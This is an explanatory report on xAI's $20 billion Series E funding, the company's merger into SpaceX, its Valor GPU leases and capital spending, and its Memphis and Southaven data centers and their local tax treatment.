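# xAI's January 2026 plan to spend its $20 billion Series E on Grok and its Memphis data centers

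## What xAI announced in January 2026

xAI is an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. On 6 January 2026 it announced that it had raised $20 billion in a Series E, one of the lettered funding rounds in which a private company takes money from large investors. xAI promised to put the money into computing infrastructure, AI products and research toward what it calls its core mission, "Understanding the Universe".

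xAI's main product is Grok, a family of large language models (programs that learn to write by processing enormous amounts of text) and the chatbot that runs on them. xAI released the first version in November 2023. In March 2025 it acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk already owned. X users can now ask Grok questions in their posts. xAI trains the models at Colossus, its first data center, in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus went into service in September 2024 with 100,000 chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $20B funding round backed by Nvidia and Cisco* (2026). xAI later began a second group of data centers in the area, Colossus 2.

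### Chips, training and gigawatts

The chips are GPUs, or graphics processing units. Engineers first designed them to draw images on screens, which takes a huge number of small calculations that a chip can do at the same time. Language models need the same kind of work, because a model is a very large collection of numbers that a computer multiplies and adds to produce each word of an answer. Most of xAI's GPUs come from Nvidia. Because each new generation is faster than the last, companies often state their capacity in "H100 equivalents", after an Nvidia GPU from 2022. A chip that does twice the work of an H100 counts as two.

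Training is the stage at which a company builds a model. The model predicts how a piece of text continues, and software compares the prediction with the real continuation and slightly adjusts the model's parameters. This process repeats for weeks or months across thousands of GPUs that have to work as one machine. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions. A single answer takes little computation, but a popular chatbot produces a great many. The same GPUs can generally do either job, but a GPU that is generating answers for users on X is not helping to train the next Grok. A company can therefore add a lot of computing capacity without getting a better model.

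In January 2026, xAI was aiming for almost 2 gigawatts of data center capacity, which SiliconANGLE equated with the electricity demand of more than a million households. A gigawatt is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts. Companies describe data centers in watts because the electricity supply limits how many chips of any generation a site can run. Some capacity figures cover only the computers ("IT power"), while others include cooling and everything else on the site. Musk did not say which his figure measured.

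### The statement, claim by claim

xAI (2026) published the news on its website under the title *xAI Raises $20B Series E*. The text runs to less than 500 words, and a list of the company's achievements in 2025 takes up much of it.

xAI's January 2026 announcement opens with the closing of its Series E, which raised $20 billion against a target of $15 billion. Three months earlier, Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (2025) had reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that xAI was increasing the round to $20 billion.

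xAI named six financial investors: Valor Equity Partners, Stepstone Group, Fidelity Management & Research Company, the Qatar Investment Authority, MGX and Baron Capital Group. It added "other key partners", so the list is incomplete. Nvidia and Cisco Investments appear separately as strategic investors, a term for backers that have a business interest in the company besides the return on their stake. The interest is easy to see here, since Nvidia sells xAI its GPUs and Cisco makes networking equipment. xAI itself tied their support to the building of "the largest GPU clusters in the world".

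xAI claimed a "decisive" advantage in computing capacity and said that its Colossus I and II data centers had ended 2025 with "over one million H100 GPU equivalents". That figure measures capacity, not the number of chips, but Gulf News' *Elon Musk's xAI raises $20 billion in Nvidia-backed funding round* reported that the two sites housed over one million GPUs. If many of the chips are newer than the H100, the real number of GPUs is well below a million. xAI offered no breakdown that would let a reader check the capacity figure.

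In the entry on the Grok 4 models, xAI wrote that it had refined Grok with reinforcement learning using "pretraining-scale compute". In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever earned a good score. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, and it traditionally used most of the computing budget. xAI was saying, in effect, that it now used as much computing for reinforcement learning as companies used to use for pretraining. This is the closest the statement comes to explaining why a chatbot maker would need so many GPUs, but xAI gave no numbers.

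xAI said it reached about 600 million people a month "across the 𝕏 and Grok apps". Because this figure combines a social network with a chatbot, it doesn't show how many people use Grok. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed later for its sale of shares, defines a monthly active user as anyone with an account who has interacted with X or Grok at least once in 30 days, which includes people who use X but never Grok.

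The rest of the list covers a voice agent that also runs in Tesla cars, the image and video generator Grok Imagine, and Grok's use of posts on X to follow current events. The only detail xAI gave about its next model was that "Grok 5 is currently in training".

xAI described its plans for the $20 billion in one sentence near the end of the announcement. It said the money would speed up its "world-leading infrastructure buildout", allow it to develop and release AI products "reaching billions of users", and pay for research that advances its mission. xAI listed infrastructure first, and the strategic investors' support was also for infrastructure, so it is fair to guess that data centers and chips would take the largest share, but xAI did not divide the money between models and data centers or publish a budget for either. It gave no dates for any building or for Grok 5. It also left out its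 valuation, the amount each investor put in, and how much of the total was debt.

Reporters filled a few of these gaps from unnamed sources. *Musk's xAI closed US$20 bil funding with Nvidia backing*, a Bloomberg story by Arroyo and Ludlow, comes closest to giving a breakdown of the round. It reports that people familiar with the matter had described a plan for up to $12.5 billion of debt to buy Nvidia processors for xAI's use. Under that plan, chips alone could have taken more than 60 percent of the round.

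### Where Tennessee comes in

The words "Memphis" and "Tennessee" do not appear in xAI's statement. Readers who thought the company had announced a building program in Tennessee got that from press coverage and from knowing where Colossus is.

Some outlets linked the funding directly to Memphis. MediaPost's *xAI Raises Billions In Additional Funding* said that xAI planned to use the money for a third data center near Memphis and to train Grok 5. Capital Brief's *Elon Musk's xAI closes USD20b Series E with Nvidia backing* was slightly more cautious, saying the raise "is expected to support" the expansion of the Memphis site. Both readings are plausible. The statement mentions Colossus I and II, and a week before its release Musk had announced the purchase of another building in the area. Bloomberg had also reported in October that the chips in the financing plan were for Colossus 2, which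 it said was in Memphis.

The new building was in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. In its filing, SpaceX places the original Colossus on Paul R. Lowry Road in Memphis and defines Colossus II as data centers "in Memphis, Tennessee and in Southaven, Mississippi". It was therefore accurate to describe the data centers as "near Memphis", but only partly accurate to say they were "in Tennessee". The location affects taxes and permits because two states and two sets of local authorities are involved.

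### How the press presented the plan that week

*Musk's xAI raises $20 billion in upsized Series E funding round* (Srivastava, 2026), a Reuters report, kept close to xAI's own wording on infrastructure, products and research. It added its own judgment that xAI was expanding its data centers as it tried to "close the gap" with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. When Reuters asked for comment, xAI replied by email, "Legacy Media Lies".

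The New York Times' *Elon Musk's xAI raises $20 billion* (2026) also described xAI as catching up. By the time Musk founded the company, its rivals OpenAI and Google already had products that generated text and images, and he responded by spending aggressively on data centers in Memphis. Two people with knowledge of the deal told the paper that it could value xAI at more than $230 billion. The article also says xAI planned to use the funding to "expand its decisive compute advantage", but xAI's statement used that phrase to describe 2025, not its plans for the new money. The error may be harmless, since xAI did promise to speed up its infrastructure, but it gives the plan a more definite aim than the company had stated.

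Arroyo and Ludlow at Bloomberg paid more attention to xAI's need for cash, describing the company as "especially eager for capital" and noting that it had not said how much of the funding was debt and how much was equity. Silberling (2026) made the same point about debt and equity in the TechCrunch story *xAI says it raised $20B in Series E funding*. Arroyo and Ludlow also wrote that the industry regards data center capacity as necessary for top models, but that some people dispute how much additional computing power improves them, a doubt central to xAI's plan.

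Taken together, the company's and reporters' accounts suggest that xAI claimed to lead in chips while it trailed in products. That is a good position if more computing power reliably makes better models, since better products should follow. Otherwise, xAI was raising money to extend the one lead it already claimed. MediaPost wrote that other technology companies had surpassed xAI in GPUs, but its own example weakens that claim, because it credited Meta with over 600,000 H100 equivalents, well short of the million that xAI reported.

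Several of the stories also covered how users had been getting Grok to produce sexualized images of real people, including children, without their consent. Arroyo and Ludlow reported alarm among regulators, and Gulf News described a growing international backlash. In its statement, xAI praised the image generator's speed and quality but did not mention any of this.

### From January to June 2026

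On 8 January, two days after the funding news, Mississippi governor Tate Reeves announced that xAI would invest more than $20 billion in Southaven. According to the Mississippi Governor's Office's *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026), xAI had bought a building there and was converting it into a data center called MACROHARDRR, which was due to begin operating in February. Musk called it the company's "third massive data center in the greater Memphis area". Reuters' *Musk's xAI to invest over $20 billion in Mississippi data center* (2026) lists ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as the rivals xAI hoped to match.

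The first $20 billion figure is the money xAI had raised for all its purposes, and the second is what it expected to invest at one site. The governor's office did not mention the Series E, and xAI had not mentioned Southaven. Spending the whole round on MACROHARDRR would have left none of it for Grok 5 or research.

xAI's time as an independent company ended on 2 February, 27 days after the announcement, when SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired it. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, reported that Musk was pushing to put AI data centers in space. Of the combined value, xAI accounted for $250 billion, according to people familiar with the deal who spoke to Bloomberg for *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

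The merger with SpaceX let outsiders learn more about the spending. A private company can announce a $20 billion funding round and never report how it spent the money, but SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US law requires companies that do so to disclose their finances. Much of what is publicly known about the spending comes from SpaceX's registration statement, in which the company recast its past accounts to include xAI and X and reported Grok, X and the data centers together as its "AI segment".

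SpaceX priced its shares at $135 each on 11 June and raised $75 billion, more than double the previous record, set by Saudi Aramco in 2019, as Bloomberg reported in *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. The stock closed at $160.95, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Michigan Public (2026). SpaceX renamed the AI business SpaceXAI in July and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, though many people still call it SpaceXAI.

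## Where the money came from and how fast it was spent

xAI never said how much each investor had put into the Series E, and the first firm figure came from a company that it had not named. On 28 January 2026 Tesla, Musk's electric car maker, disclosed in its quarterly earnings report that it had contributed $2 billion, according to IFR's *SpaceX purchase of xAI brings relief* (2026). Tesla bought Series E preferred stock, a class of shares whose holders usually rank ahead of ordinary shareholders if the company fails. Its money made up a tenth of the round. SpaceX had also invested $2 billion in xAI, in an earlier round in July 2025, so two of Musk's other companies were supporting xAI before the merger.

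Tesla's xAI shares became SpaceX shares in February. In the prospectus for its June share sale, SpaceX listed Tesla as the owner of just under 19 million shares, worth about $2.6 billion at the $135 offering price. If all of them came from Tesla's Series E investment, that investment gained more than 25% on paper within five months.

Nvidia had planned to invest as much as $2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026). Nvidia is also xAI's main supplier, so some of the cash it pays for xAI shares comes back as revenue when xAI buys GPUs. Such deals raise the worry that a supplier can make demand for its product look stronger than it is by helping customers pay. But even the full $2 billion would have covered only about a quarter of what xAI's business spent on buildings and equipment in the first three months of 2026, so most of the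 money behind that demand had to come from elsewhere. If xAI failed, though, Nvidia would lose a large customer and its stake at the same time.

Tesla is in a similar position on a smaller scale. xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from it in 2025 and another $303 million in the first four months of 2026, mostly large batteries.

### Equity or debt?

A company that sells equity gives investors a share of the business and never has to pay them back, but it has to repay debt with interest even if the business does poorly.

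xAI left the split open, but the law firm that advised it described the whole round as equity. The day after the announcement, the firm posted a notice under the title Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Advises xAI in Latest $20 Billion Equity Financing* (2026). Its lawyers would have seen the contracts, which gives the label some weight, but it is a headline on a page of client news and the notice has no breakdown. Bloomberg's sources had earlier described a mix, with up to $12.5 billion of debt for Nvidia processors. In loans of that kind the chips serve as collateral, so the lenders can take them if the borrower stops paying.

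SpaceX's recast accounts fit the reported mix of debt and equity a little better than they fit $20 billion of equity arriving in January, but they don't settle the question. In the first quarter of 2026, the combined company took in $7.4 billion more from selling shares than it had a year earlier. If investors had paid $20 billion for new xAI shares in January, the increase should have been much larger. A $20 billion round with $12.5 billion of debt would leave $7.5 billion of equity, which is close to the actual increase. That may be a coincidence. The round had been in the works for months, so some investors could have paid before the new year, and the figure includes any shares that SpaceX itself sold.

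### How the Valor leases work

xAI was also getting GPUs without buying them outright. Valor Equity Partners, the first name on xAI's list of Series E investors, is a private equity firm whose founder and chief executive is Antonio Gracias. In October 2025 an xAI subsidiary called CTC signed a lease with Valor for GPUs, and it signed two more in January and April 2026, as Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s best friend could make more than $100 billion*, reported for Fortune.

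Valor pays for the GPUs and formally owns them. CTC leases them for use in xAI's data centers, and its regular payments over the life of a lease have to repay Valor's money plus a return. If CTC doesn't pay, SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries has to. The arrangement lets xAI start using the chips without paying the full price up front, but the payments are fixed and run for years, while newer chips will probably make the equipment less valuable.

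The three leases commit CTC to payments of $6.99 billion, $6.63 billion and $6.59 billion, or $20.2 billion in all. The total happens to be close to the size of the Series E, but the payments are spread over several years. CTC paid $885 million of the total in 2025 and $1.9 billion from January to April 2026.

These contracts are called leases, but SpaceX's accounts record them as debt because they are "failed sale-leasebacks". Suppose CTC sells GPUs to an investor for $1 billion and agrees to pay $1.4 billion over several years to keep using them. If the investor takes control of the chips, CTC has made a sale and is now renting them. If CTC keeps control in practice, accountants disregard the sale, keep the chips in CTC's accounts, and treat the $1 billion as a loan and the other $400 million as interest.

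Roytburg found $9 billion of debt to Valor on SpaceX's balance sheet. That is much less than $20.2 billion, partly because the larger figure includes future interest and partly because the last balance sheet in the prospectus is dated 31 March, before the third lease. Ben's Bites' *Draft IPO prospectus* relayed a report from The Information that SpaceX's debt rose from $14 billion to about $23 billion in 2025, partly because of a $4.5 billion lease deal with Valor. Two deals of that size would account for the $9 billion Roytburg found.

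Roytburg also wrote that SpaceX's auditor, PwC, had "refused" to treat the contracts as normal leases, which would have kept the debt off the balance sheet. This seems to be an inference, because Roytburg cites no one who saw PwC and SpaceX disagree. World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* reported the same accounting treatment without mentioning a dispute, and a company can reach this result by applying the rules to its own contracts.

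### A director on both sides of the deal

Gracias sits on SpaceX's board. Roytburg describes him as Musk's best friend and says Gracias lent Musk $1 million when Tesla was close to bankruptcy. Gracias's firm invested in xAI's Series E, leases chips to xAI, and owns a large stake in SpaceX, which now backs the lease payments. That stake is about 4 percent of all SpaceX shares, according to Bloomberg's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026). Roytburg gives 7.3 percent, which is the firm's share of only one class of stock.

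Valor's side has some reason, as a shareholder, to want SpaceX to pay less on the leases, but not enough to remove the conflict of interest. For every extra dollar SpaceX pays, Valor's side receives a dollar as the owner of the chips and loses about four cents as a shareholder.

Two governance experts criticized the arrangement in Roytburg's article. Nell Minow of ValueEdge Advisors called the leases "deeply troubling" and the worst deal with an insider she had seen in four decades. Robert Willens of Columbia Business School pointed out that SpaceX does not promise that the Valor leases are on terms no worse than a stranger would have offered. Companies commonly make that promise about deals with insiders, and SpaceX makes it about its dealings with Tesla. Willens said that if the terms are too generous, the payments could work as a "disguised dividend" to Gracias.

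The missing sentence is weaker evidence than Willens suggests. SpaceX also omits it when describing xAI's agreements with Tesla, so SpaceX may just have been unwilling to vouch for contracts that xAI signed before the merger. That doesn't explain why the sentence is missing for the April lease, which CTC signed when SpaceX already owned CTC.

Minow and Willens also objected that SpaceX does not say whether Gracias stayed out of the board's decisions on the leases. This matters most for the April lease and for any guarantee that SpaceX itself gave, since xAI was still a separate company when CTC signed the first two leases. Roytburg reads the guarantee as a sign that xAI couldn't get this financing on its own credit. That is possible, but the guarantor may be a SpaceX subsidiary, possibly xAI itself.

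Neither SpaceX nor Valor answered Fortune's request for comment, but SpaceX's prospectus disclosed Gracias's two roles, the size of each lease and the payments so far. It also said that SpaceX would adopt a written policy when it went public, requiring the board's audit committee to review deals of more than $120,000 with directors and other insiders. A committee member with an interest in a deal can't take part in the discussion or vote. The policy would answer much of the criticism for future leases, but it came too late for the three that CTC had already signed. SpaceX did not report that anyone independent had checked the price of those leases.

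### How long $20 billion lasts

Capital expenditure is money spent on things that last for years, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. SpaceX reports it separately for its AI segment. The table's figures through March 2026 come from the prospectus, those for the second quarter come from Fortune (2026), and those for the third come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The last column divides $20 billion by the average spending per quarter.

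| Period | AI capital expenditure | Quarters that $20 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $463 million | 173 |
| 2024 | $5.6 billion | 14.2 |
| 2025 | $12.7 billion | 6.3 |
| January to March 2026 | $7.7 billion | 2.6 |
| April to June 2026 | $15.8 billion | 1.3 |
| July to September 2026 | $16.4 billion | 1.2 |

The first-quarter rate of $7.723 billion is the fairest one to use for the Series E because it covers the months just after the announcement. At that rate, $20 billion would last about 2.6 quarters, or just under eight months. If xAI had started the year with the full amount and used it only for this spending, the money would have run out in late August.

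The spending sped up. SpaceX attributed the first-quarter increase to the rapid expansion of its ground-based data centers, and in the second quarter the AI segment spent twice as much as in the first. If it spent evenly through that quarter, its total for the year passed $20 billion around 10 June, the day before SpaceX priced its shares. By the end of September the total was about $40 billion, twice the size of the Series E.

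The calculation leaves out the cost of running the business. The AI segment had an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter, but adding the whole loss to capital expenditure would count some chips twice. About $1.5 billion of it was depreciation, which spreads the price of equipment over the years it is used. Another $0.4 billion was pay in shares rather than cash. Without these and a small restructuring credit, the loss was about $0.6 billion, and including that amount shortens the estimate from 2.6 quarters to 2.4.

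It also leaves out the Valor leases. Payments to Valor use up cash, which shortens the period. But SpaceX's accounts treat the leased chips as its own, so the capital expenditure may include GPUs that Valor paid for. The Series E would not have had to cover those, which would lengthen the period.

No public document connects Series E dollars to particular purchases. xAI had other cash and loans, and after 2 February its money was part of SpaceX's. The 2.6-quarter figure compares the size of the round with the rate of spending. It doesn't show whether xAI spent the Series E on data centers or when it finished spending the money.

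Revenue was far too small to fund the build at this stage. The AI segment brought in $3.2 billion in 2025, up from $2.6 billion in 2024, and much of it came from advertising and subscriptions on X. For each dollar of revenue in 2025, the segment had about three dollars of operating costs and spent another four on lasting assets. Its operating loss grew from $1.6 billion in 2024 to $6.4 billion in 2025, and research and development was the largest cause. Nearly all of the $4 billion loss in 2023 came from writing down the Twitter brand after Musk renamed the network X.

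IFR reported in February that xAI was burning about $1 billion a month, which roughly matches the 2025 accounts. An investor who assumed that pace in January would have expected the $20 billion Series E to last 20 months, into the second half of 2027. But by the first quarter of 2026, capital expenditure and cash operating losses together came to almost $2.8 billion a month.

### Two ways to read the merger

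SpaceX bought xAI for $250 billion, which IFR called the largest acquisition ever, ahead of Vodafone's purchase of Mannesmann in 2000. SpaceX paid entirely in its own shares, so the deal itself gave xAI no cash to spend on chips. But xAI gained a parent company that could borrow on better terms and was about to sell shares to the public.

Many observers saw the merger with SpaceX as a rescue of xAI. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) contrasted SpaceX, a successful rocket company, with xAI, which had billions of dollars of debt, well-funded rivals and little revenue. One investor told IFR that xAI "can't finance itself" and that SpaceX's shareholders should be furious. Musk had made a similar deal in March 2025, when xAI bought X. That deal eased years of concern about X's debt and gave X's investors shares in a faster-growing company.

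Musk gave a strategic reason, arguing that AI will need more electricity than the world can supply on the ground without hardship for communities and the environment. He said the only way to keep growing is to put data centers in orbit. SpaceX has the rockets and satellite factories for this, and xAI has the models that would use the computing power. SpaceX's *S-1* (2026), the first public version of its registration statement, gave investors the same explanation. Analysts at the research firm MoffettNathanson called the capital needed for a million satellites "simply enormous" and did not expect a full build soon.

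The merger with SpaceX could both help xAI with a shortage of money and serve a long-term plan. xAI had closed a $20 billion round a month earlier, which suggests it was not about to collapse. But that round was worth less than eight months of capital expenditure, and xAI would soon have had to ask investors for more. SpaceX attributed the jump in AI spending in early 2026 to data centers on the ground. For that year, at least, the merger did much more for xAI's financing than for computing in space.

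The money to rescue xAI had to come from lenders and new shareholders, because SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses roughly paid for themselves and had little left over for GPUs. Some of the coverage implied that SpaceX's profits funded the rescue, and IFR wrote that the company generated about $8 billion in annual profit on which Musk could now draw. The prospectus gives a similar figure for 2025, $7.8 billion for the two businesses together, but that is earnings before depreciation and several other costs. The businesses also had $8 billion of capital expenditure that year.

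### The bridge loan and the share sale

In March 2026 SpaceX borrowed $20 billion from a group of lenders through a bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company takes while it arranges more permanent funding. It used the money to pay off five older debts, two owed by X and three by xAI. One was a set of xAI notes with 12.5 percent interest, a rate lenders charge when they see a serious risk of not being repaid. Unlike the bridge loan, those notes also required collateral.

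The interest rate on the new loan was 4.58 percent at the end of March. This cut the yearly interest on each billion dollars of the old notes from $125 million to about $46 million. The lenders were now relying on the whole of SpaceX, including its satellite internet business, Starlink. xAI's own prospects had not improved enough in a few weeks to explain such a large drop.

Most of the $20 billion loan did not pay for new computing capacity. Repayments of old debt and early-repayment costs were $14.7 billion higher in the first quarter than a year earlier, which left roughly $5 billion of the loan for other purposes. SpaceX ended March with $29.1 billion of debt and $23.7 billion in cash and securities it could sell quickly.

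Peers pointed out in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*, in The Information, that SpaceX burned through $16 billion in the second quarter, twice its revenue. Without the $75 billion it raised from its share sale in June, almost four times the Series E, another quarter like that would have used up more than the company had left.

SpaceX could not spend all of the $75 billion on data centers. The bridge loan's terms required SpaceX to repay it with money from the share sale within six months of receiving the proceeds, by mid-December 2026. Repaying the $20 billion leaves about $55 billion before fees, which also had to cover rockets and satellites. At the third-quarter rate of $19.6 billion in capital expenditure for the whole company, $55 billion would last about 2.8 quarters, only slightly longer than the Series E would have lasted at the early-2026 rate of spending on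 AI alone.

Shareholders noticed the spending. Fortune calculated that the second-quarter pace came to $73.5 billion a year, compared with the $48.7 billion analysts had expected. On 4 August, the day of SpaceX's first earnings report as a public company, the shares closed at $125.33, below the price buyers had paid in June, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). They fell by more than 8 percent after the market closed. When its share price is low, the company has to sell a larger stake for each dollar it raises.

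By then the AI segment was earning more of its own money. Its second-quarter revenue rose to $2.56 billion from $737 million a year earlier, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). SiliconANGLE put the segment's operating loss for the quarter at $1.26 billion, about half the first quarter's. In the third quarter, revenue nearly tripled to $7.56 billion. Much of the growth came from renting computing capacity to other AI companies, and SpaceX had also bought Cursor, which makes coding software.

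The AI segment may have made its first operating profit in that quarter. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX as a whole earned $2.79 billion from operations, including $2.37 billion from the business that includes Starlink. Rockets and AI together earned the other $0.4 billion. The rocket business had lost more than $500 million in each of the two previous quarters, so unless it improved sharply, AI made a profit.

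An operating profit is still far from enough to pay for the build. The segment's capital expenditure in the third quarter was more than twice its revenue, so it would have needed outside money even with no operating costs. Analysts expect this to continue for years. Gerut cites forecasts from the research firm Visible Alpha that SpaceX's capital expenditure will rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and that its debt will reach $350 billion in 2029.

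## The data centers in Memphis and Southaven

Memphis is in the southwestern corner of Tennessee and borders the state of Mississippi to the south. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis. xAI began work there in 2024 and had the first GPUs running that September.

Colossus 2 began in a Memphis warehouse of about one million square feet. xAI bought the warehouse on 7 March 2025, along with two neighboring sites totaling 100 acres, according to the SemiAnalysis report *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025). The building is in the Whitehaven neighborhood, just north of the Mississippi state line, and gets its electricity from a power plant on the Mississippi side (Gaffney, 2026, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*). The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing Datacenter Dynamics, dates the opening to January 2026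 (*Spam и Gun Range*, 2026). xAI had already counted Colossus 2 in its computing capacity for the end of 2025, so some of the chips were probably in place earlier.

At the end of December 2025, Musk announced the purchase of MACROHARDRR, a building in Southaven, Mississippi. It has 800,000 square feet of floor space, according to *xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven data center* (Corder and Tyson, 2026). xAI expected to start operations there in February 2026, but *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (Strebig, 2026) still listed the site as under construction on 4 September.

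### How xAI builds quickly

Developers of new data centers usually buy land, get permits, put up a building, wait for a grid connection and then install the computers. At its first three sites, xAI avoided putting up a building, one of the slowest steps, by using existing buildings with large open floors.

Crews then installed the power equipment, cooling, racks (the cabinets that hold the computers) and network at the same time. If each job took three months, doing all four at once would cut the total from a year to three months, as long as the equipment arrived on time and the crews could work around each other. A delay in any one job can leave expensive GPUs idle.

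Some racks were in place at Colossus 2 by July 2025, while the rest of the site was under construction. On 22 August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of equipment. They saw no substation or turbines next to the building, because xAI was generating the power in Southaven and running lines across the state border. By late 2026, according to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026), the company often looked for a building's power supply after construction had begun. It was also trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to house construction workers and partly to settle noise complaints.

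xAI says it built the first cluster at Colossus 1 in 122 days and the first at Colossus 2 in 91 days, and compares these times with two years for a new data center. The comparison flatters xAI because the two years include putting up the building, which someone else had already done in Memphis. xAI's figures also cover only the first cluster at each site, not the finished data center. At Colossus 2, 91 days from the purchase would have ended on 6 June 2025, about seven months before the reported opening, so the count must leave out a large part of the project.

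Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues made a better comparison by counting from the purchase of the warehouse. They found that xAI took six months to reach about 200 megawatts of cooling, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to reach the same amount at a rival site. That makes xAI two and a half times as fast, well short of the factor of eight that xAI's own comparison implies. These times are also for cooling, and GPUs start work some time after the building is ready.

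MACROHARDRR shows that a ready-made shell doesn't guarantee a fast opening. Seven months after its planned start, crews were still working on it.

### Several buildings, one cluster

In its prospectus, SpaceX claimed to be the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". "Coherent" appears to mean that all the GPUs can work on the same training run as if they were one computer. A company with ten separate clusters of 20,000 GPUs can train ten models at once, but it can't use all 200,000 GPUs to train one. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues used the word the same way when they called Colossus 1 the largest single coherent cluster in full operation in September 2025. They made an exception for Google, which is skilled at training across several data centers.

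The GPUs training a model can be in different buildings. Engineers can give each group of GPUs its own copy of the model and a different share of the training text. Each group calculates an adjustment to the model's parameters. The groups then exchange these adjustments and average them, and each group applies the average to its copy before the next step begins. One group can be in Memphis and another in Southaven, provided that the exchange is quick.

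The distance between the buildings adds little delay. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so ten kilometers of cable adds 0.05 milliseconds, while a training step for a large model can take seconds. The amount of data matters much more. If a model has a trillion parameters and each adjustment takes up two bytes, a full set of adjustments is two trillion bytes. A single 800-gigabit-per-second link would take 20 seconds to send it, and the GPUs would spend much of that time waiting. A thousand such links would take 0.02 seconds. Joining buildings into one cluster therefore takes a lot of fiber and switching equipment. A fault in one building can also hold up the others, because every group of GPUs has to wait for the slowest.

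Adding a building to the campus doesn't automatically add it to the training cluster. In January 2026, Musk said MACROHARDRR would bring "our Colossus training compute" to about 2 gigawatts and called the result "by far the most powerful AI system on Earth", according to the Mississippi Governor's Office. The three sites form one system only if the network between them has enough capacity and xAI uses them for the same training run. Later plans for Colossus 2 included a building for inference, which doesn't need the sites to work as one system because a small group of GPUs can answer a user's question without the others.

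### What Mississippi offered

In an announcement on 8 January, Governor Reeves promised more than $20 billion of investment and "hundreds of permanent jobs" across DeSoto County, which includes Southaven. He also predicted thousands of indirect jobs with subcontractors, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday.

Mississippi requires much less in return for its tax breaks. A company must invest at least $20 million and create at least 20 full-time jobs that pay 125 percent of the average state wage, or about $62,000 a year (Lin, 2026, *What incentives are available to data centers in Mississippi?*). Before 2019, the minimums were $50 million and 50 jobs. Harress (2026) reported in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that a development of six data centers was expected to create 100 jobs. Even if all 100 came from the first $20 billion, each would correspond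 to $200 million of investment. Construction will temporarily employ far more people.

Mississippi exempts xAI from its sales and use tax, corporate income tax and franchise tax, which companies pay on their capital. The Associated Press traced the waivers to incentives passed in 2024. Lin says the 2024 law was part of a special package for Amazon and that xAI uses the state's standard program. Bill Cork, the head of the state's development agency, also said xAI was getting the same incentives as other data centers. Amazon's package exempts equipment permanently and requires 1,000 jobs, while the standard equipment exemption lasts ten years.

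The sales tax exemption is probably the most valuable of the three, since servers are usually a data center's largest expense and operators replace them every few years. At Mississippi's general sales tax rate of 7 percent, the state would collect $70 million on each $1 billion of taxable equipment. The state did not immediately tell the Associated Press how much revenue it would give up.

Southaven and DeSoto County also agreed to reduce xAI's property taxes through a "fee in lieu", a negotiated payment that replaces the normal tax. An agenda of the Mississippi Development Authority names the other party as MZX Tech, an xAI affiliate. Under state rules, the fee can be as low as one third of the normal tax. An agreement can run for 30 years, but no single piece of property can get the lower rate for more than ten. But if xAI replaces its servers every five years or so, each new set can start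 its own ten-year period, and xAI might never pay the full tax on most of its equipment while the agreement lasts.

### What Memphis and Shelby County receive

xAI did not get a formal tax break in Memphis, but it has paid much less than its reported investment would suggest. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, had said that xAI invested $12 billion in Colossus 1. The company's tax records put the taxable investment at $2.2 billion, according to reporting quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Paying Far Less in Local Taxes Than Forecasted*. Local tax officials said they had worked with the company to shield equipment from tax. The Daily Memphian's *Here’s what xAI will pay in property taxes* described the result as amounting to a tax break.

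xAI paid Shelby County, which includes Memphis, $12.5 million in property taxes for 2025. The county expected almost $28 million once the second data center came onto the tax rolls, according to Hardiman, in *Tax revenue from xAI projected to double*. The assessor valued the two Memphis data centers at $3.5 billion in March 2026, as Hardiman (2026) reported in *XAI properties appraised at $3.5 billion, documents show*. SpaceX's AI segment had spent more than $18 billion on lasting assets in the previous two years. Some of that went elsewhere, and computers lose taxable value quickly as they age, but the gap is still very large.

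A quarter of the city property tax that Memphis collects from xAI goes to neighborhoods within five miles of the data centers. The City Council approved this plan, the Community Benefit Ordinance, 11–0 in August 2025, as Dries (2025) reported in *City Council votes on xAI tax revenue, MATA money, Oak Court OK*. The first payment was about $3.3 million, which implies that the city received about $13 million from the tax. Of the $3.3 million, $2 million will pay for home repairs, according to Haslam (2026) in *$3.26 million in SpaceX AI data center revenue will be pumped back*. Low-income residents can get up to $25,000 each, so the $2 million would cover 80 homes at the maximum grant.

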